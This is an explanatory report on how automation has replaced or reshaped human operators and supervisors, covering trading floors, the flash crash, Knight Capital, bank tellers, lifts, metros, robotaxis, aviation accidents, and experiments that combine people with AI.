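The NYSE floor lost work to rival trading venues, most of them electronic, as well as to the exchange's own computers. In the five years before Schapiro's testimony, the NYSE's share of trading in its listed companies fell from nearly 80% to about 26%.

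Specialists lost their jobs quickly once the NYSE combined floor trading with electronic trading. In 2007, UBS reportedly cut 23 of its 30 floor staff, and the specialist firm Van der Moolen cut 55 jobs, or 30% of its US workforce, according to Finextra's *Nyse e-trading takes toll on floor specialists*. Financial Planning's *NYSE Brokers Dwindle to 800* reports that the share of trades involving specialists fell from one in seven to one in 30 over five years. In October 2008, the exchange replaced the specialist role with a market-maker role that had different duties. Goldman Sachs paid $5.4 billion for a large specialist firm in 2000 and put that firm's floor-trading unit up for sale for $30 million in 2014, according to the Los Angeles Times (2014).

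Chicago's futures pits, where traders used hand signals to buy and sell, also lost most of their workers. Finance Magnates' *Resistance is Futile* reports that floor staff fell from over 10,000 in the 1990s to about 1,200 when the exchange company CME Group decided to close most of its futures pits. By then the pits handled about 1% of its futures trading. CME Group closed its remaining pits when the pandemic began and later announced that all but one would stay closed (CME Group, 2021).

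The few remaining floor traders at the NYSE seem to be useful. The exchange closed its floor on 23 March 2020 because of COVID-19 and continued trading electronically. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compared how trading changed in the affected shares and in a control group, since the whole market was in turmoil that month. Without the floor, the gap between buying and selling prices widened and pricing errors grew, relative to the control group. Yet of the 13 registered US exchanges, only the NYSE still used floor traders in 2023 (University at Buffalo, 2023), which suggests that people can improve the result of an automated task without most employers finding the improvement worth a salary.

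### Goldman's 600 traders

The best-known figure about automation on Wall Street is that Goldman Sachs had 600 share traders in 2000 and only two in 2017. MIT Technology Review (2017) reported it from a talk by Marty Chavez, then a senior Goldman executive. Business Insider India's *One statistic perfectly encapsulates the impact of technology on Wall Street jobs* (2015) had earlier reported a fall to "fewer than 10". The two figures are compatible, since they were reported more than a year apart, but both come from Chavez, so they don't confirm each other.

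The fall from 600 traders to two happened at one New York desk that traded US shares, not across the whole bank. Some 200 computer engineers supported the programs that replaced the traders. If all 200 were new and worked only for that desk, its total staff fell to 202, a drop of about two-thirds rather than more than 99%. Chavez also said that one engineer could replace four currency traders, a reduction of 75%.

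Even the lower estimate depends on who counts as a trader. Across the industry, electronic trades brought in only about 45% of the revenue from share trading in 2017, so people in other jobs, such as salespeople, may still have handled orders for large clients. Starting from 2000, the desk's peak, also exaggerates the decline. Neither article reports how many of the 600 traders Goldman dismissed and how many it moved elsewhere.

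Goldman employed about 9,000 engineers, roughly a third of its staff. This shows how much the bank's work had changed, but most of those engineers had not replaced traders.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The staff of the SEC and of the CFTC, which regulates futures, investigated together. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, reproduce much of their account:

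1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell many times a second, absorbed some of the first contracts. They and others soon began selling too, and between 2:41 and 2:44 the price fell by about 3%.
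3. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, passing many of them back and forth. As FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports, they bought only about 200 more than they sold.
4. At 2:45:28, less than 1% of the morning's buying interest remained. The exchange's computer automatically stopped E-mini trades for five seconds, while still accepting new orders. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.
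5. Many individual shares kept falling. Firms' trading programs had paused because of the sudden price moves, and some firms withdrew from the market entirely. Orders to sell then met placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use, some at a penny a share.
6. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its earlier price. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

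The selling program set its pace by trading volume, which was a poor guide to how much investors wanted to buy. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next was 900. If high-frequency traders then passed contracts among themselves until volume reached 20,000, the target rose to 1,800, although no additional investors wanted to buy. A person selling by hand might have noticed the falling price and waited. But people had chosen the program's settings, including the instruction to ignore the price.

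Schapiro (2011) thought that replacing specialists with high-frequency traders had made the 2010 crash worse. *Remarks Before the Investment Company Institute's General Membership Meeting* compared it with a sudden fall in May 1962, when specialists accounted for about 17% of trading and bought more than they sold during the decline. In 2010, high-frequency traders accounted for over half of trading and were aggressive sellers overall. The Dow Jones index fell as much as 6.3% during the day in 1962 and 9.9% in 2010.

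Two days are too few to show that human dealers prevent crashes. In her Senate testimony, Schapiro noted that the crash of October 1987 was steeper and lasted longer, although trading was slower and relied less on technology. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders in the E-mini traded the same way during the 2010 crash as on the previous three days. These traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

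### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The failure at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 began with a technician's mistake. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reports a loss of over $460 million, more than the often-quoted $440 million.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to different exchanges. Power Peg, an old function in the router, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left it on the computers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

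In July 2012 Knight installed new code for an NYSE programme due to start on 1 August. The code reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. No colleague checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began e-mailing a group of staff with the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them.

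When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth sent orders without stopping. Senior staff soon noticed large holdings building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, and heavy trading made its figures late and inaccurate. Staff couldn't quickly find the cause because the account collected trades from several sources.

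The technology team tried to fix the problem while the router stayed connected to the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which caused Power Peg to run on those as well. Knight stopped the orders about 45 minutes after they began. By then, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own.

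People were watching for most of the event, but they had a poor display, no clear rule on when to disconnect the router, and a wrong theory of the fault. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented it. A second technician could have done that check in a short time in July, and no one would have had to think quickly on 1 August.

### Limits, circuit breakers and kill switches

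Regulators responded to the flash crash mainly by adding automatic limits, since a person cannot check millions of orders as they leave. The main controls work at different points:

- **Pre-trade limits** block an order before it reaches the market. A rule the SEC adopted in November 2010 requires brokers to stop orders that exceed set credit or capital limits, or that look like errors or duplicates.
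- **Circuit breakers** halt trading after a large price move. The first version for individual shares, introduced in June 2010, used a 10% move within five minutes. Schapiro later said it would have left at least 98% of the disrupted trades on 6 May unaffected. The current version also keeps trades within a price band, and it pauses a share if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.
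- **Kill switches** block a firm's new orders and can cancel those still waiting. Exchanges began offering them after Knight's failure.

The rule on pre-trade limits did not prevent Knight's losses, although it had been in force for about a year and Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied. In October 2011 the firm had already lost nearly $7.5 million when it accidentally traded on test data. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. It had automatic shutdowns for some trading strategies, but not for the router. Knight paid $12 million in what SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

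The controls leave the slower work to people, who set the limits, test and approve new code, investigate alerts, judge whether a trade was an obvious error, and decide when a system can safely restart. When a technical fault stopped NYSE trading for over three hours in 2015, staff cancelled about 700,000 orders by hand before rebooting, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Resumes Trading Following Glitch; Cyber Attack Ruled Out*. They had time because a halted market is close to a safe state.

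SEC (2020) staff reviewed the research and concluded that automation has made markets better on ordinary days, though some types of trading program may make periods of unusual stress worse. Circuit breakers limit that risk without bringing back floor traders. They halted the whole US stock market for 15 minutes on each of four days in March 2020.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

The economist James Bessen popularised the example of bank tellers in 2015. Cash machines spread through the US from the 1970s, and between 1988 and 2004 the average number of tellers in an urban branch fell from 20 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%.

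By the staffing formula, those figures give 13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93, so the new branches offset most but not quite all of the loss. Branches would have had to grow by 54% to keep every urban teller. Even so, the US as a whole had slightly more tellers in the mid-2000s than in 1980. This was partly because branches became cheaper and partly because states and Congress removed restrictions on where banks could open them. Tellers also came to spend less time counting cash and more time selling accounts and loans.

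The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 550,000 bank tellers in 2010 and about 350,000 in 2023, and it expects the decline to continue. Banks closed branches as customers began to pay bills and deposit cheques by phone. Cash machines had made it worthwhile to open more branches by reducing the labour each one needed, but phone banking gave customers less reason to visit them. Bessen was right about the effect of cash machines, but the fact that tellers' jobs survived them doesn't show that a job will survive later technologies.

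### Loans, fraud and money laundering

Banks automate individual decisions when a mistake is small or easy to reverse, and send more of the others to staff. Practice varies between banks, but the usual division is roughly this:

| Decision | What software usually does alone | What usually goes to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | Approves or declines it within seconds | Disputed payments and complicated fraud |
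| Credit card or small loan | Approves or refuses clear cases | Conflicting documents and borderline cases |
| Mortgage or large business loan | Scores the applicant and may recommend a decision | Final approval in many cases |
| Money-laundering check | Searches payments and raises alerts | Deciding whether to report a customer |

Card payments are the clearest case of machines making decisions without human review. A shop can't wait while an employee reads a customer's spending history. If the software wrongly blocks a payment, the customer can usually confirm it by phone and try again. If it misses a fraud, the bank often refunds the customer. The losses are small compared with the cost of reviewing every purchase.

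Some lenders have fully automated decisions on personal loans. Chavez said that software ran Marcus, Goldman's online lending business, "with no human intervention", according to MIT Technology Review. He was describing how Marcus made loans, so the business may still have had staff. Goldman later stopped offering these loans after heavy losses in its consumer business. The losses alone don't show that the software chose borrowers badly, because the bank had also spent heavily to expand.

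Software that checks for money laundering has had nearly the opposite effect on jobs from electronic trading. No bank could pay people to read every transfer, so the software mostly does work that nobody did before. But it also raises many alerts that analysts must review, and banks commonly find that more than nine in ten are false. Suppose the software examines 10 million payments a month and flags one in a thousand. If each of the 10,000 alerts takes an analyst half an hour, the bank needs 5,000 hours of work a month, or about 38 people at 130 hours each. Better software could remove much of this work by raising fewer false alerts, even if a person still made every decision to report a customer.

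In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, UK financial firms classed only 2% of their uses of AI as fully autonomous. Machines could still often act alone in finance, because the survey counted uses, not decisions, and one fraud program can make millions of decisions a day. The survey also left out the simpler rule-based programs that trading firms and banks have relied on for decades.

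### What banks have announced about AI

Most of the large job cuts that banks have linked to AI began as plans. JPMorgan told investors in May 2025 that it expected operations staff in its consumer bank to fall by about 10% over five years. The Singapore bank DBS said in February 2025 that it would cut about 4,000 temporary and contract jobs over three years, mostly by letting contracts end, and create about 1,000 jobs related to AI. Such plans reflect what managers expect, and perhaps what they want investors to hear, but they aren't evidence that the software can do the work.

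In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 redundancies in customer service after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced the number of calls reaching staff, but the union said calls were rising and employees were working overtime. In August the bank admitted that it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant and offered to let the workers stay.

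Klarna, a Swedish payments company with a banking licence, shrank from about 5,500 employees in 2022 to about 3,400 at the end of 2024, mainly because it stopped replacing people who left. Its chief executive credited AI, but the company had also laid people off in 2022 to cut costs, before it introduced its AI assistant. In 2025 Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again, saying that customers should always be able to speak to a person.

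The Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 countries on risks to the financial system, warned in its 2024 and 2025 reports on AI that many firms may come to depend on the same few suppliers and models. Firms using similar models could sell the same assets at the same time, and a person supervising the software at one firm might see nothing wrong with it.

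## Where has the operator been removed altogether?

Lifts, some metros and robotaxis carry passengers with no operator on board, although an error in any of them can kill. In lifts and metros, operators stayed for decades after machines could do most of their work. They disappeared only where the vehicle could stop safely by itself and someone elsewhere could then help the passengers.

### Lifts

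Early lift operators stopped the car level with each floor by hand and opened and closed the doors. In Henn's *Remembering when driverless elevators drew skepticism*, the historian Lee Gray says that passengers sometimes jumped for a departing car. If one tripped and fell in the doorway, the operator had no time to stop the car.

Inventors first automated how a lift stops. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* describes an 1891 design in which a moving band carried a cam past a row of switches, one for each floor. When the cam reached the switch for the chosen floor, it cut the current and the car stopped. Push-button lifts suited private houses and small apartment buildings, where few people wanted the lift at the same time. In a busy office building, several lifts had to share many calls. According to Gray's history, Otis engineers completed one of the first automatic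 systems for this in early 1925, but operators still rode in the cars.

Other devices took over the lift operator's safety work. Catches that grip the guide rails if the car falls too fast date from the nineteenth century. Interlocks, which keep a lift from moving while its doors are open, followed in the 1920s, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Later that decade, Westinghouse began developing a light beam to keep automatic doors from hitting passengers, according to Elevator World's *Door Reversal Devices*. The first operatorless lift was installed in 1950 in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas, according to The Health Care Blog. This presumably means the first in a large modern building, since households had by then used push-button lifts for half a century.

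Figures from the U.S. Census Bureau show that the number of US lift operators rose throughout those years.

| Year | Lift operators |
|---|---|
| 1910 | 25,000 |
| 1920 | 41,000 |
| 1930 | 68,000 |
| 1940 | 87,000 |
| 1950 | 97,000 |
| 1960 | 77,000 |
| 1970 | 37,000 |

Building owners kept paying operators for a time even in fully automatic lifts, because tenants wanted them. In 1954 The New Yorker reported that staff would run most of the automatic lifts in big new buildings until the owners thought tenants were brave enough to press the buttons themselves. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes the article and describes the recorded voices that Westinghouse and Otis added to guide nervous passengers, including one message that began "Be calm". Gray recalls in Gizmodo that people walked in, looked for the operator and walked straight back out.

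New York's lift operators went on strike in September 1945, and 1.5 million office workers couldn't get to their jobs, according to Gizmodo. The strike gave owners a good reason to want lifts that didn't need operators, and people often credit it with the switch to automatic lifts. But it did not cause an immediate fall in the number of operators, and the United States had more of them in 1950 than in 1940. Automatic lifts for large buildings were only just arriving, and owners could not replace thousands of old lifts at once. New York's operators had also gone on strike in 1920, when owners had no automatic alternative, and more than 5,000 went back to work under new agreements.

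Unions argued that lift operators protected passengers from crime as well as accidents. In 1953 a Chicago union leader told tenants that operators could have prevented robberies and murders, according to the Pessimists Archive. New York had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 by 1963, according to a union president in a news report reproduced by Realtime1960s. Some women refused to board an empty car, and some newer buildings had installed television cameras in their lifts so that someone could watch passengers remotely.

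The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) reports economist James Bessen's finding that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 census, that of lift operator. The finding is narrower than it sounds because it leaves out telegraph operators, whose technology became obsolete, and because the census counted aircraft navigators together with pilots, so the navigator's role could disappear without removing an occupation from the list.

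### Metros

Engineers divide metros into four grades of automation.

| Grade | Who drives between stations | Who handles doors and departure | Staff on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Driver, with automatic braking as a safeguard | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Computer | Driver | Driver in the cab |
| 3 | Computer | Attendant or computer | Attendant, who need not sit at the front |
| 4 | Computer | Computer | None required |

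London's Victoria line has run at grade 2 since it opened in 1968. The operator closes the doors and presses two start buttons together. The train then accelerates, responds to signals and stops at the next station automatically. Automation did remove the guard's job. Other Underground trains carried a guard as well as a driver, but the Victoria line opened without guards, and the last line to use them stopped in 2000.

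The remaining operator checks that nobody is caught in the doors, watches the track at stations, drives if the automation fails and leads passengers out in an emergency. Removing the operator would mean rebuilding much of the line. Its platforms have no doors between passengers and the track, and its narrow tunnels have no side walkway, so people usually have to leave a stranded train through the end and walk along the track. The drivers' unions strongly oppose unattended trains.

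Paris line 1 had run at grade 2 since 1972, so RATP, which runs the line, started from much the same position. It fitted chest-high platform doors station by station, mostly at night, while the line stayed open. The first unattended trains entered service in November 2011 and shared the track with driven trains until the conversion was complete in December 2012. With the doors in place, nobody had to watch for people falling onto the track at stations, so RATP did not need a computer that could recognise a person there.

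If an unattended train loses contact with the signalling system, it brakes. Controllers can then see and speak to the passengers, try to restart the train remotely, or send staff to it. But a train with a fire on board should normally continue to the next station, because smoke and darkness make it dangerous to get out in a tunnel.

Line 1 had more than 200 drivers. RATP moved most of them to other lines instead of dismissing them, and some became supervisors. It could do this because it employed thousands of metro drivers and needed to replace those who retired. Automation still reduced the number of jobs, but this affected future applicants instead of current staff. RATP can also add trains at short notice without finding drivers for them. During the long Paris transport strike of 2019–20, line 1 kept running while most of the network closed.

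Serious accidents on unattended lines have been rare, but a train can stop safely only if the system detects that it needs to stop. In 1993 an unattended train in Osaka failed to stop at its terminus and hit the buffers, injuring about 200 people. In 2019 a broken wire in a Yokohama train kept the command to change direction from reaching its motors, so the train set off the wrong way and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. Accident rates are difficult to compare fairly with those of driven metros because unattended lines are usually newer and have better barriers.

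### Robotaxis

Companies can't physically separate robotaxis from every pedestrian, so they restrict where the cars drive and rely on sensors to detect people there. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published percentages imply roughly these totals.

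| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |

The figures for human drivers come from police records and are weighted toward the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the benchmark for injury crashes because it assumes 32% of them are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 74%. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports required by federal regulators and publishes the data for others to check.

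The comparison has other limits. The benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers, so beating it does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober professional. It also does not adjust for the time of day. Deaths alone are too rare for a useful comparison at this mileage. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT says firm conclusions are difficult because Waymo constantly changes its software and vehicles, so today's cars may behave differently from those that drove many of the miles.

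The benchmark also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has recently had trouble. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars drove into an active construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in every city. It said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but similar incidents had led to an earlier pause in May, and its corrections had not solved the problem.

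These incidents are consistent with the crash figures, which cover other roads, but they show that a good average safety record on city streets is weak evidence of safety in a different environment. Stopping is also less safe on a freeway, where a stationary car in a traffic lane may be hit at high speed.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any one time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That ratio may have changed, because the fleet has since grown by about half, to 4,488 cars, the number covered by two recent recalls according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) reports 40 cars per operator at the Chinese company WeRide, which had reported 10 a year earlier, and 20 at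 its rival Pony AI. In Saudi Arabia, WeRide still had one operator for every three cars.

Waymo's assistants do not watch the cars continuously. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, a car requests help when it encounters something ambiguous, and an assistant may answer a question or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving in the meantime, often resolves the question before the answer arrives, and can reject the advice. Unlike in ordinary supervisory control, the car rather than the person determines when the person gets involved. Specially trained staff can also move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, though by February they had used this tool only in training. If the connection fails, the car should find a place to pull over by itself.

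Other companies give their staff more control. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff help. Waymo's car can reject bad advice, but the report cites a case in which one illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

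Staffing 70 remote-assistance posts around the clock takes about 380 people, each working 1,600 hours a year. Waymo was then providing 400,000 trips a week. If a full-time taxi driver completes 80 trips a week, the same service would need 5,000 drivers, or 13 for each remote assistant. Waymo also employs mechanics, cleaners and other depot staff, as a conventional taxi fleet would, so the overall saving in staff is proportionally smaller. The service did not necessarily cost 5,000 drivers their jobs, because some passengers would otherwise have walked, driven themselves or stayed at home.

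Simultaneous requests can overwhelm remote assistants, as they could overwhelm a ground pilot shared among several flights. On 20 December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but so many requests arrived at once that some cars had to wait, which added to the congestion. A stopped robotaxi can also block a fire engine, even if its passengers are safe. At a later hearing reported by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, city officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews to move its disabled cars.

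### What an airliner lacks

Lifts, metros and robotaxis all operate in a restricted environment: a shaft, a protected track or a set of approved streets. They can usually stop without much danger, and people at a distance can then help. The safe stop makes it much easier to restrict the environment enough and to provide remote help, because a vehicle can wait when it reaches something its designers did not expect, and an assistant who takes a minute to answer causes a delay instead of a crash.

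Air traffic control gives an airliner a fairly restricted environment, and people on the ground can advise the crew by radio, although they cannot fly the aircraft. But an airliner in flight cannot stop safely while the crew waits for advice. At 480 knots it travels eight nautical miles a minute, and over an ocean the nearest runway may be more than an hour away.

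## Does a human supervisor make an automated system safer?

Airline pilots spend most of a flight watching the automation. Radiologists who use AI and the doctors who check Utah's prescription software have a similar job. In experiments, people generally do better with AI than without it, but the pair often does worse than the AI would alone. This only partly supports the common assumption that a person and a machine together are safer than either alone. Accidents also show that supervisors may be least able to take over when it matters most.

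### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a British psychologist, set out the problem in 1983 with examples from industrial plants and cockpits. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Designers see the operator as unreliable, so they automate every task they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody knew how to automate.
2. One of these is taking over when the automation fails. By then something is usually wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill than in normal running.
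3. Meanwhile, the automation does the everyday work that used to keep operators in practice. Their manual control gets clumsier, and they find it harder to recall how the plant behaves.
4. They also lack an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to build one up, but an emergency may allow only seconds.

People also struggle to watch for the failure. Laboratory studies found that even highly motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display where little happens. An alarm can detect the failure instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator has what Bainbridge called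 an "impossible task", because they cannot check each decision as it happens.

The damage automation does to supervisors' skills may appear late. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running plants by hand, which their successors would never acquire. She also suggested that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

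Her paper argues from earlier studies and doesn't measure how often supervisors fail. She considered people less effective under time pressure, but impressive problem solvers when they have time. *The ironies of human factors* goes further, arguing that engineers treat variation in how people work as a fault, although few of their solutions would work without it.

### Air France 447

The crash of Air France 447 on 1 June 2009 closely matches Bainbridge's argument. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The French accident investigators, the BEA, found that the speed readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift (summarised in Particle News, 2026). All 228 people on board died.

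According to the BEA's report, the crew were poorly placed to take over. The captain was resting, and the two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at 35,000 feet. Neither had trained in manual flying or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the aircraft was soon stalling. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It then stopped because the computers treated speeds below 60 knots as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later.

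One crash isn't enough to estimate how often supervisors fail. The BEA also examined more than a dozen earlier flights on which similar Airbuses had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise, and those crews kept control.

French courts have disagreed about who was to blame for the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal overturned a 2023 acquittal, convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The court held the companies solely responsible. Airways reports that the court listed inadequate pilot training among the known risks the companies should have dealt with sooner. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026). If the judgment stands, companies in France that rely on people as a fallback could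 face criminal liability for failing to prepare them.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX relied on pilots reacting quickly and correctly. The aircraft's MCAS software pushed the nose down if a sensor showed that the wings were close to a stall, and it used only one sensor at a time. Boeing assumed that if the sensor failed, pilots would recognise a familiar type of fault, counter the movement and switch off the motor moving the tail surface. A US congressional investigation later reported that the assumed reaction time was about four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

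Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the Boeing 737 MAX's nose down, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to MCAS without simulating the sensor failure that triggered it in the accidents. That failure also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and it made the two pilots' instruments show different speeds and altitudes. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals before the first crash. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times without identifying the cause. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor that MCAS used to move the tail surface, but they couldn't move the surface back by hand at high speed.

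A day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same problem in the same aircraft, switched off the stabilizer motor and landed safely. But assessing safety requires knowing how many crews would succeed, and Boeing had not measured this under realistic conditions. Much of the later improvement came from depending less on the pilots. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once each time the sensors indicate a risk of stalling, and leave the pilots enough control to overcome it. Regulators also required simulator training.

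### People and AI in experiments

Accidents show how supervision can fail, but not how well it usually works. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported the differences in standard deviations, as Hedges' g. Researchers usually call a g of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. The two analyses had almost no studies in common.

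| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Whichever was better alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

In the 2024 analysis, the result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. When people were better, the pair outperformed both, with an average effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, with an average effect size of -0.54. In one set of experiments, people classified 81% of bird pictures correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

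A reviewer can make a good machine worse by overruling it when it is right. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. The reviewer changes accuracy by

e·c − (1 − e)·s

Suppose the machine is wrong once in 100 cases and the reviewer corrects half of its errors. The reviewer still lowers overall accuracy if they wrongly change more than about one in 200 of its correct answers. If the machine is wrong only once in 10,000 cases, that limit falls to about one in 20,000, which few people could manage.

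In safety-critical work, however, missing an error often does far more harm than overruling a correct answer, and a simple accuracy score counts the two mistakes equally. If a missed error does 100 times as much harm, the reviewer of the better machine can wrongly overrule about one in 200 correct answers and still do more good than harm. Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis also involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and their results varied widely, so they are better evidence about routine decisions than about rare disasters.

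Judging whether an AI system is behaving safely can be just as difficult. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Groups of three people got 62.5% right, and the AI model Sonnet got 65.3%. The groups and Sonnet made different mistakes, so picking the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78%.

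When people saw the model's suggestions, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions the model got wrong and rose by 7.3 percentage points on questions it got right. Their overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so that figure barely reflects these changes. The participants were online workers, and the study was not designed to prove that the suggestions caused the changes, but the pattern is what automation bias would produce.

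### Radiologists with AI predictions

Specialists are also prone to automation bias. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which radiologists normally got about 80% of mammograms right. When they were given a wrong answer that they believed came from an AI, they got only 20% to 45% right. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

Doctors can also give AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, paid 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist worked with the X-ray alone, with the X-ray and AI predictions, with the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, and with all three. The researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

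The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance and made them about 4% slower. The radiologists did use the predictions, moving their own estimates about 18% closer to them. This improved their performance when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and worsened it when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Seeing the patient's history did improve their performance, which suggests that the radiologists had something useful to add.

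Agarwal and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated it as an independent opinion, although the prediction and their judgement were both based partly on the same image. If a faint shadow looks like pneumonia to both a radiologist and the AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be. The researchers estimate that someone who combined the prediction with their own judgement correctly would have been more accurate than the AI alone.

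The software dated from 2019, and the radiologists had little time to learn its weaknesses. About 48% of the radiologists did improve with its help. Radiologists using AI also found more cancers in the Swedish mammography trial, so a different tool and way of working may produce better results.

### The Polish endoscopists

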